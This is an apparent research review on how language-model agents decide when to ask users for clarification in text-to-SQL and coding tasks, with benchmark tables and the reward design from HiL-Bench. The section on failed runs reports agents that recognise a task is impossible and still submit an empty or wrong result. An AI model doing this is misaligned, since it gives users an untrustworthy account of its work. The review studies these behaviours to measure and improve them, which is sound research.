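An error message reliably shows that a query is wrong, but most wrong queries don't produce one. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined queries that GPT-4o had written for BIRD. Every query that failed to run was wrong, but these made up only 3% of the wrong queries. The other wrong queries ran normally and returned the wrong answer. GPT-4o was right on 56% of the questions in this test, compared with 31% without hints in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so the two sets of errors may differ.

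Empty and odd results reveal more errors in some systems than in others. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested separate warning signs on BIRD queries from three text-to-SQL systems, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One sign is an abnormal result. Another is a condition in the query that matches no rows, such as a filter for "jesenik" when no row has that spelling.

| System | Wrong queries caught by an abnormal result | Precision | Wrong queries caught by an empty condition | Precision |
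|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 37% | 99.7% | 47% | 96% |
| CHESS | 13% | 98.5% | 11% | 81% |
| MAC-SQL | 7% | 100% | 8% | 76% |

MAC-SQL already runs its queries and repairs those that fail, which probably explains why so few of its remaining errors show up in the execution results. Those results may therefore help less in a system that has already used them to fix its drafts. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment could not make such repairs.

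Precision is high partly because BIRD's reference queries always return something. *SafeQL* (2026) follows the common practice of treating an empty result as an error, but notes that a query that returns nothing may be correct in practice. In a company where "none" is often the right answer, asking the user about every empty result would interrupt them much more often than these figures suggest.

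A warning sign can be rare and still account for the improvements that Wu and colleagues found. Moving a fixable task from the middle of the order of asking to the front raises AUDBC by about half of that task's share of all fixable tasks. Going from Write then Ask to Execute then Ask raised GPT-4o's AUDBC by 0.025. Moving about 5% of its fixable tasks, or 1% of all its tasks, would produce that gain. The same estimate gives about 3% of all tasks for GPT-4 Turbo and 5% for GPT-3.5. The execution result may have been very informative on a few tasks and little help on the rest.

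Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had trouble judging a query from its text. Gong and colleagues asked it whether each query correctly answered the question, and it rejected between 8% and 43% of the wrong ones, depending on which system wrote them. When it gave a probability instead, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.73, so the probabilities partly separated wrong queries from correct ones, but a cut-off of 0.5 caught at most 18% of the wrong ones. Similarly, in Write then Ask, a draft gives a model some evidence of error but rarely a clear sign.

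### Results that look fine

A model can write a query that returns a plausible number but answers a slightly different question from the one asked. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for the average rental price per day of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6/4, or $1.50. Both queries run, and neither result looks wrong.

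Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 204 requests that left a choice of this kind open. They instructed the models to state any assumption that the request did not settle and to supply queries for other interpretations. The models mentioned the open choice in only 38–70% of cases. This was rarely due to a lack of skill, since a model explicitly asked for an interpretation it had left out could compute it correctly in 72–94% of cases.

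These are recent models, and an execution result would not have alerted them to the choice. Although a bad result is a reason to doubt the draft, a good result is only weak evidence that the model understood the request. A system that asks only when a result looks suspicious will miss the mistakes the user is least likely to notice.

Such requests also affect the scores in experiments on BIRD. Xu and colleagues found 156 questions in its development set, about one in ten, whose answer changes under another interpretation. They judged both interpretations valid for 79 of these, and accepting either one raised the four models' accuracy on those 79 from 25% to 57%. The scoring used by Wu and colleagues counts a request for support as unnecessary if the model happens to choose the interpretation in the answer key, even though the user might have meant the other one.

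### Drafting first with a newer model

Wu and colleagues' experiment covers one task, one kind of support and models from 2024. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could explore the database, run SQL and question a simulated user. In the basic version, it decided when to ask. In the draft-first version, it explored the database, wrote a complete query with its best guess at every uncertain point, and then looked for decisions that neither the request nor the database supported. It asked about these one at a time, for example "I'm computing X as [formula]. Is this correct?"

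Drafting first made almost no difference to accuracy.

| Tasks | Accuracy, basic agent | Accuracy, draft-first agent | Gaps asked about, basic | Gaps asked about, draft-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Interact Lite (171 tasks) | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.9% | 71.6% |
| BIRD-Interact Full (225 tasks) | 67.1% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| Modified Spider (297 tasks) | 73.4% | 74.1% | 87.4% | 88.2% |

The draft-first agent solved two more tasks than the basic one on the first set, four fewer on the second and two more on the third. It asked slightly more questions on all three. Another version explored the database and then listed every gap in the request before asking anything. Its questions covered 81%, 79% and 93% of the gaps. For this model, listing the gaps first led to higher accuracy on all three sets than writing a draft and checking it for guesses.

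This agrees with the weak results for Write then Ask, but it doesn't replicate them. All the agents could run queries before they asked, so none had to decide from the request alone. Every task had gaps, and the researchers kept only the BIRD-Interact tasks that the agent could solve once it knew the missing facts. The experiment therefore measures how well the agents found gaps, not whether a draft helps a model recognise that it needs no help. It also doesn't measure how much an execution result improves a newer model's decisions, because no version of the agent went without one.

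### Asking after an error: HLR-SQL

Some systems use an execution error as a signal to ask. One is *HLR-SQL*, by Eckmann, Urban and colleagues (2026). It builds a long query from smaller ones, runs each of them, and keeps up to ten rows of each result in memory. At each step it chooses what to do next, and one option is to ask a person. Its instructions are to ask after an execution error or when it detects a possible ambiguity in the question.

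Eckmann and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o mini on Spider-HJ, a benchmark they made by splitting the tables of an older one. The questions stay the same, but answering them takes more joins, the operations that combine tables. Being able to ask raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.2% with two joins, from 21.5% to 42.8% with six, and from 8.3% to 20.8% with 20. On BEAVER, a benchmark intended to reflect real-world databases, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 18.2%.

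The simulated user makes these gains hard to interpret. It was a second copy of GPT-4o mini that could see the correct SQL. It could therefore help the agent with the query itself, as well as with what the user wanted. HLR-SQL asked it 14,483 questions, or almost three per task. Eckmann and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of 1,446:

- 69% were about the schema, such as which column stores the genre.
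- 22% were about SQL, such as how to write the join conditions.
- 9% were about valid values or the rules of the business.

An agent could answer many of the schema questions by reading the schema, and most people who need text-to-SQL couldn't answer the SQL questions. Only the last group is mainly about things a user is likely to know and the database may not show. Spider-HJ probably exaggerates this pattern, because its difficulty comes from its tables and its questions are mostly clear.

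One of the errors shows why a failed query is a poor reason to interrupt someone. The agent looked for a flight number in the table of airlines and got an error because the column didn't exist. It then asked the user where the flight number was stored, though it could have found in the schema that it needed to join the table of flights. Eckmann and colleagues didn't test the two reasons for asking separately, so the gains may have come mostly from questions about ambiguity, or from the SQL help that the simulated user could give.

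A more sensible rule is to let the model try to repair a query that fails to run, and to ask only if the repair depends on a fact it can't look up. After an empty result, the model can first check the spelling of names and the format of dates. If it finds nothing wrong, it can tell the user what it searched for and ask whether that was the right thing to count.

### What each method costs

Direct Ask needs two calls to the model per task, one for the decision and one for the query. Write then Ask needs a draft, a decision and, if the model asks, a second query, which averages 2.4 calls at a user burden of 0.4. Execute then Ask needs the same number of calls, plus one run of the draft. Direct Ask also asks the user right away, while the other methods may ask after the user has turned to something else.

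The extra computing is usually cheap compared with the user's time. In the experiment by Li, Gong and colleagues, a whole BIRD-Interact task cost about $0.29 with the draft-first agent and $0.27–0.36 with the basic one. A minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $0.50, so running the draft can cover its cost even if it prevents only one unnecessary question in several tasks.

Running queries takes more computation when the tables are very large or the system has to run many versions. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) studied this trade-off with requests that could have several meanings and databases that could contain errors. The system runs different combinations of query and corrected data, and asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the answer. In 120 simulated sales tasks, each with 16 possible combinations, a version that asked as soon as it found such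 a choice ran an average of 13.2 queries and asked 0.835 questions per task. Another version kept running queries until it had determined which question would be most useful, and averaged 13.8 queries and 0.810 questions.

The second version therefore ran about 25 extra queries for every question it saved. If a question takes the user one minute, this is worthwhile as long as a query takes less than about 2.4 seconds. Both versions always reached the right answer, but they were given a list of possibilities that included it and a user who always answered correctly.

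The system was much less reliable when it ran one combination and returned its answer without asking anything. It was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. Liang and colleagues also show why the system may still need to ask a question when two queries return the same answer. Suppose completed orders add up to $100 and one pending order has no amount recorded. SQL ignores the missing amount, so the total is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. If someone later enters $50 for that order, the query that includes pending orders returns $150 and the other still returns $100. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues swapped two values in a column and reran pairs of queries that represented different interpretations. Of 1,206 pairs that had agreed, 424 now gave different answers. This matters most for a query that someone will save and run every month, because it can return the right answer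 today and a wrong one after the data changes.

Sometimes a model shouldn't run its draft at all. A query that only reads data is usually safe, but one that updates or deletes records can do damage before anyone has checked it. A developer can give the model read-only access, set a time limit, or let it work on a copy of the database. The copy has to contain realistic data, because an empty result from a nearly empty database doesn't show whether the query is wrong. Results can also contain salaries or medical records that the model has no permission to see. The system can then pass on only the error message or the number of rows, but the model won't be able to notice an implausible value.

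Other actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, often allow no trial run. The model then has only the request and its draft, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment only three of the seven models made better-than-random decisions with that information. If an action cannot be undone, it is safer to show the user what the draft would do and wait for approval, however confident the model is. For example, the model could tell the user, "This will delete the 212 customers who have not logged in since March."

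## Finding gaps in the request and in several drafts

A model that reviews a single draft of its own, as in Write then Ask, often can't tell which parts are guesses. Two other methods look for gaps in ways that don't require running code. The model can list everything the request leaves open, or write several drafts and look for places where they differ. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, compared the two methods on the same text-to-SQL tasks and found that each catches gaps the other misses.

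### What several drafts reveal

Take again the manager who asks which customers were active last quarter. Suppose the model interprets "active" as "logged in" in six of ten drafts and as "placed an order" in the other four. Any single draft would show only one meaning, but comparing all ten reveals both, so the model can ask, "Do you mean customers who logged in, or customers who placed an order?"

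A few drafts are usually enough to reveal both meanings when the model splits 60/40 between them. If it writes each draft independently, the chance that five drafts all use the same meaning is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. If it uses the second meaning in only one draft out of 20 on average, the chance that none of ten drafts uses it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and if it never uses that meaning, no number of drafts will reveal it.

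Drafts can also differ when the request is clear. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) separates the ambiguity of a task from the uncertainty of the model, since a model may give varying answers to a clear problem that is too hard for it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in an experiment where GPT-4 wrote five programs for each of 164 coding tasks. When the task descriptions were clear, 14% of the pairs of programs behaved differently in tests, compared with 28% when the descriptions were ambiguous. A system that asks whenever two drafts differ would therefore ask about many clear requests.

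The drafts have to differ in meaning, not just in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure of this called semantic entropy. They sample several answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities in each group. If *p*(*c*) is the total probability of group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

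Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. When all the answers agree, the entropy is zero. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested entropy grouped by meaning on 30 combinations of model and task. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. They warn that it doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

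Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a computer can run them. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had a model write several programs for a request and ran them on the same test inputs. If the outputs differed, it showed the model the conflicting programs and prompted it to write questions about the difference. With GPT-4, it found differing outputs in 140 of 427 short Python tasks. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of correct programs rose from 71% to 81%. However, the participants could see tests with the expected outputs, so they knew what the program should do more precisely than most users would.

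### Four methods on BIRD-Interact

Liu and Erdelt used the 300 tasks of BIRD-Interact Lite, which contain 1,550 annotated gaps. Huo and colleagues, who built the benchmark, distinguish gaps in intent from gaps in implementation. A request about "elderly people" has a gap in intent, because it doesn't give an age. A request for an average may be clear in intent but have a gap in implementation, because it leaves out how many decimal places to show. The tasks contain 826 gaps in intent and 459 in implementation. The other 265 are definitions that the annotators removed from the documentation.

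The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and three that anyone can download: GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. All four methods used the same instruction, "List every ambiguity you can identify." The wording had to be neutral because, in an earlier trial, an instruction emphasising the user's intent made the three downloadable models miss many gaps in implementation.

In the simplest method, the model reads the request, schema and documentation once and lists its questions. A second method repeats this ten times and uses another call to merge the lists. In the other two methods, the model writes ten SQL drafts, and a further call compares them and writes the questions. The model writes the drafts either in a single call, prompted for ten different interpretations, or in ten separate calls, each prompted for one query. The benchmark's simulated user then matches each question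 to an annotated gap, if it fits one. Recall is the share of gaps that at least one question matches.

| Method | Calls to the model | GLM | MiniMax | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request once | 1 | 61.5% | 62.8% | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| Read the request ten times | 11 | 67.0% | 69.5% | 63.3% | not tested |
| Compare ten drafts from one call | 2 | 59.8% | 66.0% | 52.6% | 47.2% |
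| Compare ten drafts from ten calls | 11 | 61.7% | 64.1% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| Pool the one-call reading and the one-call drafts | 3 | 70.1% | 72.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% |

Pooling the questions from the two methods that use fewer input tokens gave the best recall for every model. This used about 20,000 input tokens per task, while each of the two 11-call methods used almost 100,000.

Part of this gain comes from asking more questions. The pooled list has 12–17 questions per task, compared with 6–9 for either method alone, and a longer list would find more gaps even if both methods targeted the same kinds of gap. Reading the request ten times produces 9–12 questions and comes within about three points of the pooled result. The kinds of gap each method finds are better evidence that the two complement each other.

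### Gaps in intent and gaps in implementation

The three downloadable models found 85–92% of the gaps in intent by reading the request once, but only 28–32% of the gaps in implementation. The next table shows recall for some of the larger categories. The first figure in each cell is from reading the request once, and the second is from comparing ten drafts written in one call.

| What the request leaves open | Gaps | GLM | MiniMax | Qwen | Gemini |
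|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation or ranking the user wants | 171 | 94% / 82% | 95% / 89% | 86% / 74% | 86% / 70% |
| The table or column a word refers to | 157 | 87% / 70% | 91% / 86% | 80% / 56% | 81% / 53% |
| The type of join | 69 | 30% / 51% | 38% / 86% | 20% / 40% | 25% / 39% |
| What to do with missing values | 108 | 21% / 35% | 17% / 38% | 23% / 28% | 12% / 14% |
| The direction of sorting | 130 | 68% / 49% | 63% / 53% | 58% / 43% | 37% / 28% |
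| Rounding | 115 | 5% / 6% | 7% / 15% | 10% / 4% | 4% / 2% |

The two methods differ most clearly on the type of join. A request rarely mentions joins, so it has no vague word for the model to notice, but the model must choose a join type to write a query over two tables. Even reading the request ten times found fewer of these gaps than comparing drafts did. Sorting is an exception among the implementation choices, perhaps because a request for a ranked list makes a reader think about its order.

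One task was to write a function that calculates a vehicle's completion status from its distance data. After reading the request, GLM asked whether the result should be a percentage, a decimal or a description. After comparing drafts, it asked what should happen when the total distance is zero. Some drafts divided by the total and would fail in that case, while others guarded against it. The request doesn't mention division, so the problem is only visible once there is a formula.

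In another task, a museum requests a priority score and several budget figures for each dynasty in its collection. GLM generated a question about which priority measure to use from the request, and a question about which type of join to use from the drafts. The join type matters when related tables have missing records, because an inner join drops an artifact with no matching record, while a left join keeps it. The choice can change the museum's totals without causing an error.

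All the methods appeared to miss most of the definitions that the annotators had removed, mainly because of a fault in the scoring. One request includes the term "property leverage", and the missing definition is for "Loan-to-Value Ratio", the same concept. A question about property leverage fills both gaps, but the simulated user credits only one. When Liu and Erdelt allowed it to credit both, recall on these definitions rose from 20–30% to 72–86%. This change alone would add about nine points to overall recall when GLM looks for gaps in the request.

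### Why the models miss rounding

A model can compare drafts that differ and still not ask about the difference. Across three sets of drafts, the queries differed visibly in rounding in 44% of the tasks that had a rounding gap. In 87% of the cases where the model missed the gap in those tasks, it had asked nothing about rounding.

Liu and Erdelt suspect that the model treats rounding as cosmetic compared with differences in meaning. Treating it that way is sensible for an average someone will glance at in a meeting, but not for an invoice. In other tasks, none of the drafts rounded anything, so comparing them couldn't help.

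A more elaborate comparison of the drafts probably wouldn't solve this. In the main experiment, a program grouped the drafts by structure and summarised the differences for the model, but giving the model the raw SQL worked about as well. A developer who cares about rounding could instead have a program check whether only some of the drafts round their results, or set a standard number of decimal places so that nobody has to ask.

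### More gaps found, but little more success

A longer list of gaps is useful only if it leads to better answers. Liu and Erdelt suggested the questions to an agent at the start of each task. The agent decided which to ask, and each action used part of a limited budget. The table shows how often the agent solved the first part of the task, the ambiguous request.

| Model | No suggestions | Questions from reading the request | Pooled questions |
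|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax | 22.7% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen | 28.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Suggestions helped, although Qwen's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Adding the questions from the drafts made almost no further difference. Liu and Erdelt give two reasons. First, most of the additional gaps concern implementation, and the benchmark's annotators labelled all such gaps as non-critical. These gaps often don't affect the results of the tests that score the final query, either. For example, if every artifact in the museum database has a matching record, both types of join return the same rows. Second, the budget ran out before the agent could ask many of the questions in the longer list.

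These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The first depends on what the benchmark counts as a mistake. A company might well consider the type of join critical if its sales report leaves out customers with incomplete records. The second means that a system with a long list of possible questions also needs a way to choose among them.

Liu and Erdelt also tested Qwen on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions that each have several valid SQL queries. There is no user to ask, so the system tries to produce a query for every valid interpretation. For this test, it did run the queries and kept one for each distinct result. Precision is the share of those queries that match a valid interpretation.

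| Method | Questions with every interpretation found | Precision | Distinct queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 2.5% | 45.2% | 2.0 |
| Read the request | 7.2% | 44.5% | 2.3 |
| Read the request, plus ten drafts from ten calls | 9.4% | 38.0% | 3.4 |
| Read the request, plus ten drafts from one call | 13.4% | 20.9% | 6.9 |

Pooling with drafts from one call found every interpretation almost twice as often as reading the request alone, but by producing three times as many queries. About four in five of those queries were wrong, probably because a model told to write ten *different* interpretations invents some that no user would mean. Ten separate calls gave fewer alternatives and better precision, but still found every interpretation for fewer than one question in ten. All the gaps in AMBROSIA concern intent, so the result doesn't show whether drafts reveal implementation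 choices that matter.

### When every draft makes the same guess

Comparing separate drafts can miss a gap in the request when they all contain the same wrong assumption. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B. One task was to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, but passing the tests required the largest integer. Because the drafts agreed, comparing them gave no reason to ask for clarification.

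Researchers rewrote the task descriptions in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the type of gap, all ten drafts behaved identically and were wrong on 23–55% of the rewritten tasks, compared with a little over 10% of the original ones. The rate was also high on harder competition problems, but removing information hardly changed it, so the shared mistakes there may come mostly from a lack of skill.

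Richter and Papadakis then simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1 mini and a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, well below the 76% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions also missed the main mistake. If two wrong drafts differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists and not about the larger mistake the drafts share.

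More drafts help, but it takes about 300 that all agree to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 further drafts would behave differently. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Richter and Papadakis put the cost at over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks, or about a dollar per task. That price is affordable for an important function but not for every small edit, and the extra drafts still can't reveal an interpretation that never appears in the model's output.

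### Writing drafts to test a question

A system can combine the two methods by listing the gaps first and then writing drafts that fill each one in different ways, so the model no longer has to come up with the alternative by chance. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) tested this with two models on 40 short coding tasks, each with a deliberate gap. For each gap it listed, the model wrote two programs meant to differ only in how they filled it, and a computer ran both to find an input on which their results differed. This produced an input that separated the two intended meanings for 37 of the 40 deliberate gaps.

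The tests are needed because a list made from the request is usually too long. Mitsui had a model review ten task descriptions three times each. Each description had a deliberate gap, which the model named in all 30 reviews, but the typical review listed seven points, and only 17% of all points concerned that gap. When the model reviewed the finished program and its tests along with the description, it named the gap in only four of 30 reviews.

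Older models had a similar problem when they were asked whether a description was ambiguous. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 flagged almost every ambiguous description, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. Half of the descriptions in the test were ambiguous, so flagging every one would have scored about the same. Liu and Erdelt's results can't show this problem, because all their tasks had gaps.

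*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination on newer models. The tests used 419 programming tasks from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each missing one to three necessary details that two annotators had deleted, and 80 complete tasks. CONTRA lists possible questions and discards those that are irrelevant or that the description already answers. For each remaining question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same result and that result differs between the two answers. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that an error in one will lead to a needless question.

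The comparison included ClarifyGPT and a basic method in which the model reads the description and either asks a question or writes the program. Every method could ask up to five questions per task. Precision and recall below are averages across GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fang and colleagues report the share of correct programs for two of these models.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct programs, GPT-5.5 | Correct programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
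|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide from the description | 41.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% | 56.1% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 64.6% | 57.3% |

The basic method missed four out of five gaps, although reading the request found about 60% of the gaps in Liu and Erdelt's experiment. Both the tasks and the instructions differed. Liu and Erdelt told the model to list every gap, while the basic method let it start programming as soon as it saw no need to ask. CONTRA's list covered 50% of the gaps after filtering, before it chose which questions to ask. These models can therefore name many gaps that they don't ask about when they decide for themselves whether to ask.

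Comparing ordinary drafts helped some models but not others. ClarifyGPT raised GPT-5.5's recall from 15% to 29% but lowered Gemini's from 32% to 18%. Most of its questions with both models did not address an annotated gap.

As on BIRD-Interact, finding more gaps had little effect on the final answers. CONTRA found about twice as many gaps as the basic method, but its programs were correct only one or two percentage points more often. Some of the extra questions may have confirmed what the model would have assumed anyway, and others may have concerned tasks it couldn't solve even with the answer.

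## Letting an agent explore before it asks

Listing gaps and comparing drafts both start from material the model already has. An agent can look for more, which can greatly increase the number of gaps it notices. In the text-to-SQL half of HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Some drop without exploration was inevitable, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal gaps during the work.

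A request in ordinary words can look complete until the agent tries to match it to the database. If a user asks for a list of overcrowded schools, the agent has to search the schema and the business rules to discover that neither defines "overcrowded". An "overall rating" sounds like a single column, but the agent finds seven rating columns with similar labels.

The models in Liu and Erdelt's experiment found about 60% of the gaps without exploring, but their prompt already included the schema and documentation. The benefit therefore probably comes from the material itself, however the model gets it. A developer with a small database can put the whole schema in the prompt. With a large codebase, the agent has to decide what to read, and it may never open the file that reveals the problem.

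### How HiL-Bench hides its gaps

Trinh and colleagues took 150 tasks from BIRD and 150 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in existing codebases. They chose tasks that leading models already did well on. Annotators then removed, obscured or contradicted important information, creating three to five blockers per task and 1,131 in total.

| Type of blocker | Number | Example from SQL | Example from programming |
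|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 476 | "Overcrowded" schools, with no definition | A warning about an outdated feature, with no wording or version number |
| Ambiguous request | 408 | A "dominance rating" that could refer to several columns | Statistics to record after a scan, without saying which counts to include |
| Contradictory information | 247 | Patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric | One rule to show only the highest confidence score, and another to keep them all |

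The agent questions the simulated person through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to match each question to a blocker.

The annotators rejected any blocker whose answer an agent could find or easily guess. A missing retry count doesn't qualify, for example, because an experienced developer would guess three. Trinh and colleagues then checked that the missing answers were necessary for each task by requiring that agents without `ask_human` pass less than 5% of the time. To check that the answers were also sufficient, they required at least one model to pass at least 85% of the time when given all of them at the start.

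These checks also make the tasks unlike much real work. In HiL-Bench, exploring can reveal a blocker but never resolve it, whereas in an ordinary codebase the agent might find the answer in the next file and then shouldn't ask. HiL-Bench doesn't reward an agent for finding the answer itself, although asking about something it could have looked up does lower its precision.

### What the agents found and solved

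The models in the original experiments passed roughly 75–90% of the tasks when they had all the information, but did much worse when they had to decide what to ask. In the table, a task counts as passed if the agent solved it in at least one of three runs.

| Model | SQL: passed | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Programming: passed | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
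| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 63% | 43% | 51% | 15% | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 55% | 21% | 31% | 9% | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 43% | 65% | 52% | 0% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 52% | 69% | 59% | 32% | 55% | 43% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
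| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |

The pass rates are low partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. SQL tasks have four blockers on average. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability 0.61⁴, or about 14%. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39%. The same estimate for its programming tasks gives 7%, and it passed 9%. Missed blockers are therefore enough to explain most of its failed tasks. The same recall would cause far fewer failures on tasks with only one missing detail.

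The models also differed in how readily they asked. GPT-5.3 Codex asked about one question per SQL task, too few to find most of the blockers however good its questions were. Gemini asked 6.6 per task and found far more, but almost two-thirds of its questions found no blocker.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps are harder to notice in programming because models know many common practices and fall back on them. A missing business definition has no obvious default. This explanation fits the results for the Claude, Gemini, GLM and Kimi models, which found a much larger share of the blockers in SQL than in programming, but not those for the three GPT models, which found a slightly larger share in programming.

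### Noticing a problem and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. In one task, the business rules stated that the column `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 still used it to represent "stable economic conditions". In another, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Further exploration wouldn't have prevented the first mistake, since the agent already had the evidence against its choice.

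Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often, but didn't always act on them. In some SQL runs it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. In 20 runs where Claude had no way to ask, submitting despite clear evidence of failure made up 45% of its failures in the category that covers pursuing the wrong goal and inventing information. When it had `ask_human`, the figure was 40%, or eight runs out of 20. Eight runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can recognise it is stuck, have someone to ask, and still submit a bad answer.

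Claude also explored at length without finishing. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models. On SQL without `ask_human`, it had 40 tool-use failures, and in 33 of them it never took the decisive step, such as running the query. With `ask_human`, this happened in 21 of 30.

Gemini gained more from having someone to ask. Its failures of this kind on SQL fell from 28 to three, and its incorrect calls, such as queries with wrong column names, fell from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that incorrect calls made up most of its remaining tool-use failures, but their share grew only because Gemini stalled so much less.

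### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to get better at asking questions. They trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that receives more reward. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. An agent that asks nothing gets zero, while one that asks five questions and finds three of four blockers gets 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45.

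They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and tested both on 30 new tasks in each domain. According to Scale, the company behind the benchmark, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on programming, and pass rates rose too. Each version also improved at asking in the domain it wasn't trained on.

This transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than facts about databases. Precision rose along with recall, so the model wasn't just asking more questions. But it may have learned habits that suit the benchmark, such as asking narrow questions and assuming that something is always missing. Every task in both domains has blockers, so the model never trained on a task where it should ask nothing.

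The reward also penalizes unsuccessful questions only lightly. On a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.55 (0.3 plus 0.25 at the end), while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A developer whose users are busy would need a larger penalty and complete tasks in training.

### Newer models and different instructions

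Agents have improved quickly at these tasks. On Scale's leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77% and Grok 4.7 passed 76%, all with the option to ask. By the same estimate as before, an 80% pass rate implies that the agent finds about four in five blockers on each run. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original results for both domains combined, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. But on the leaderboard alone, the best models pass twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

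Newer versions don't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% compared with 40% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 35% compared with 42% for Opus 4.7, although these differences are within the margins of error. The ranking also omits how many questions each agent asked, so developers can't use it to tell which model would burden users least.

An agent's behaviour depends on its model and on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it step by step. The original experiments all used a harness called SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested commercial harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, the agents rarely asked anything. Some of the harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has finished planning and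 started work, which is when many of these gaps appear.

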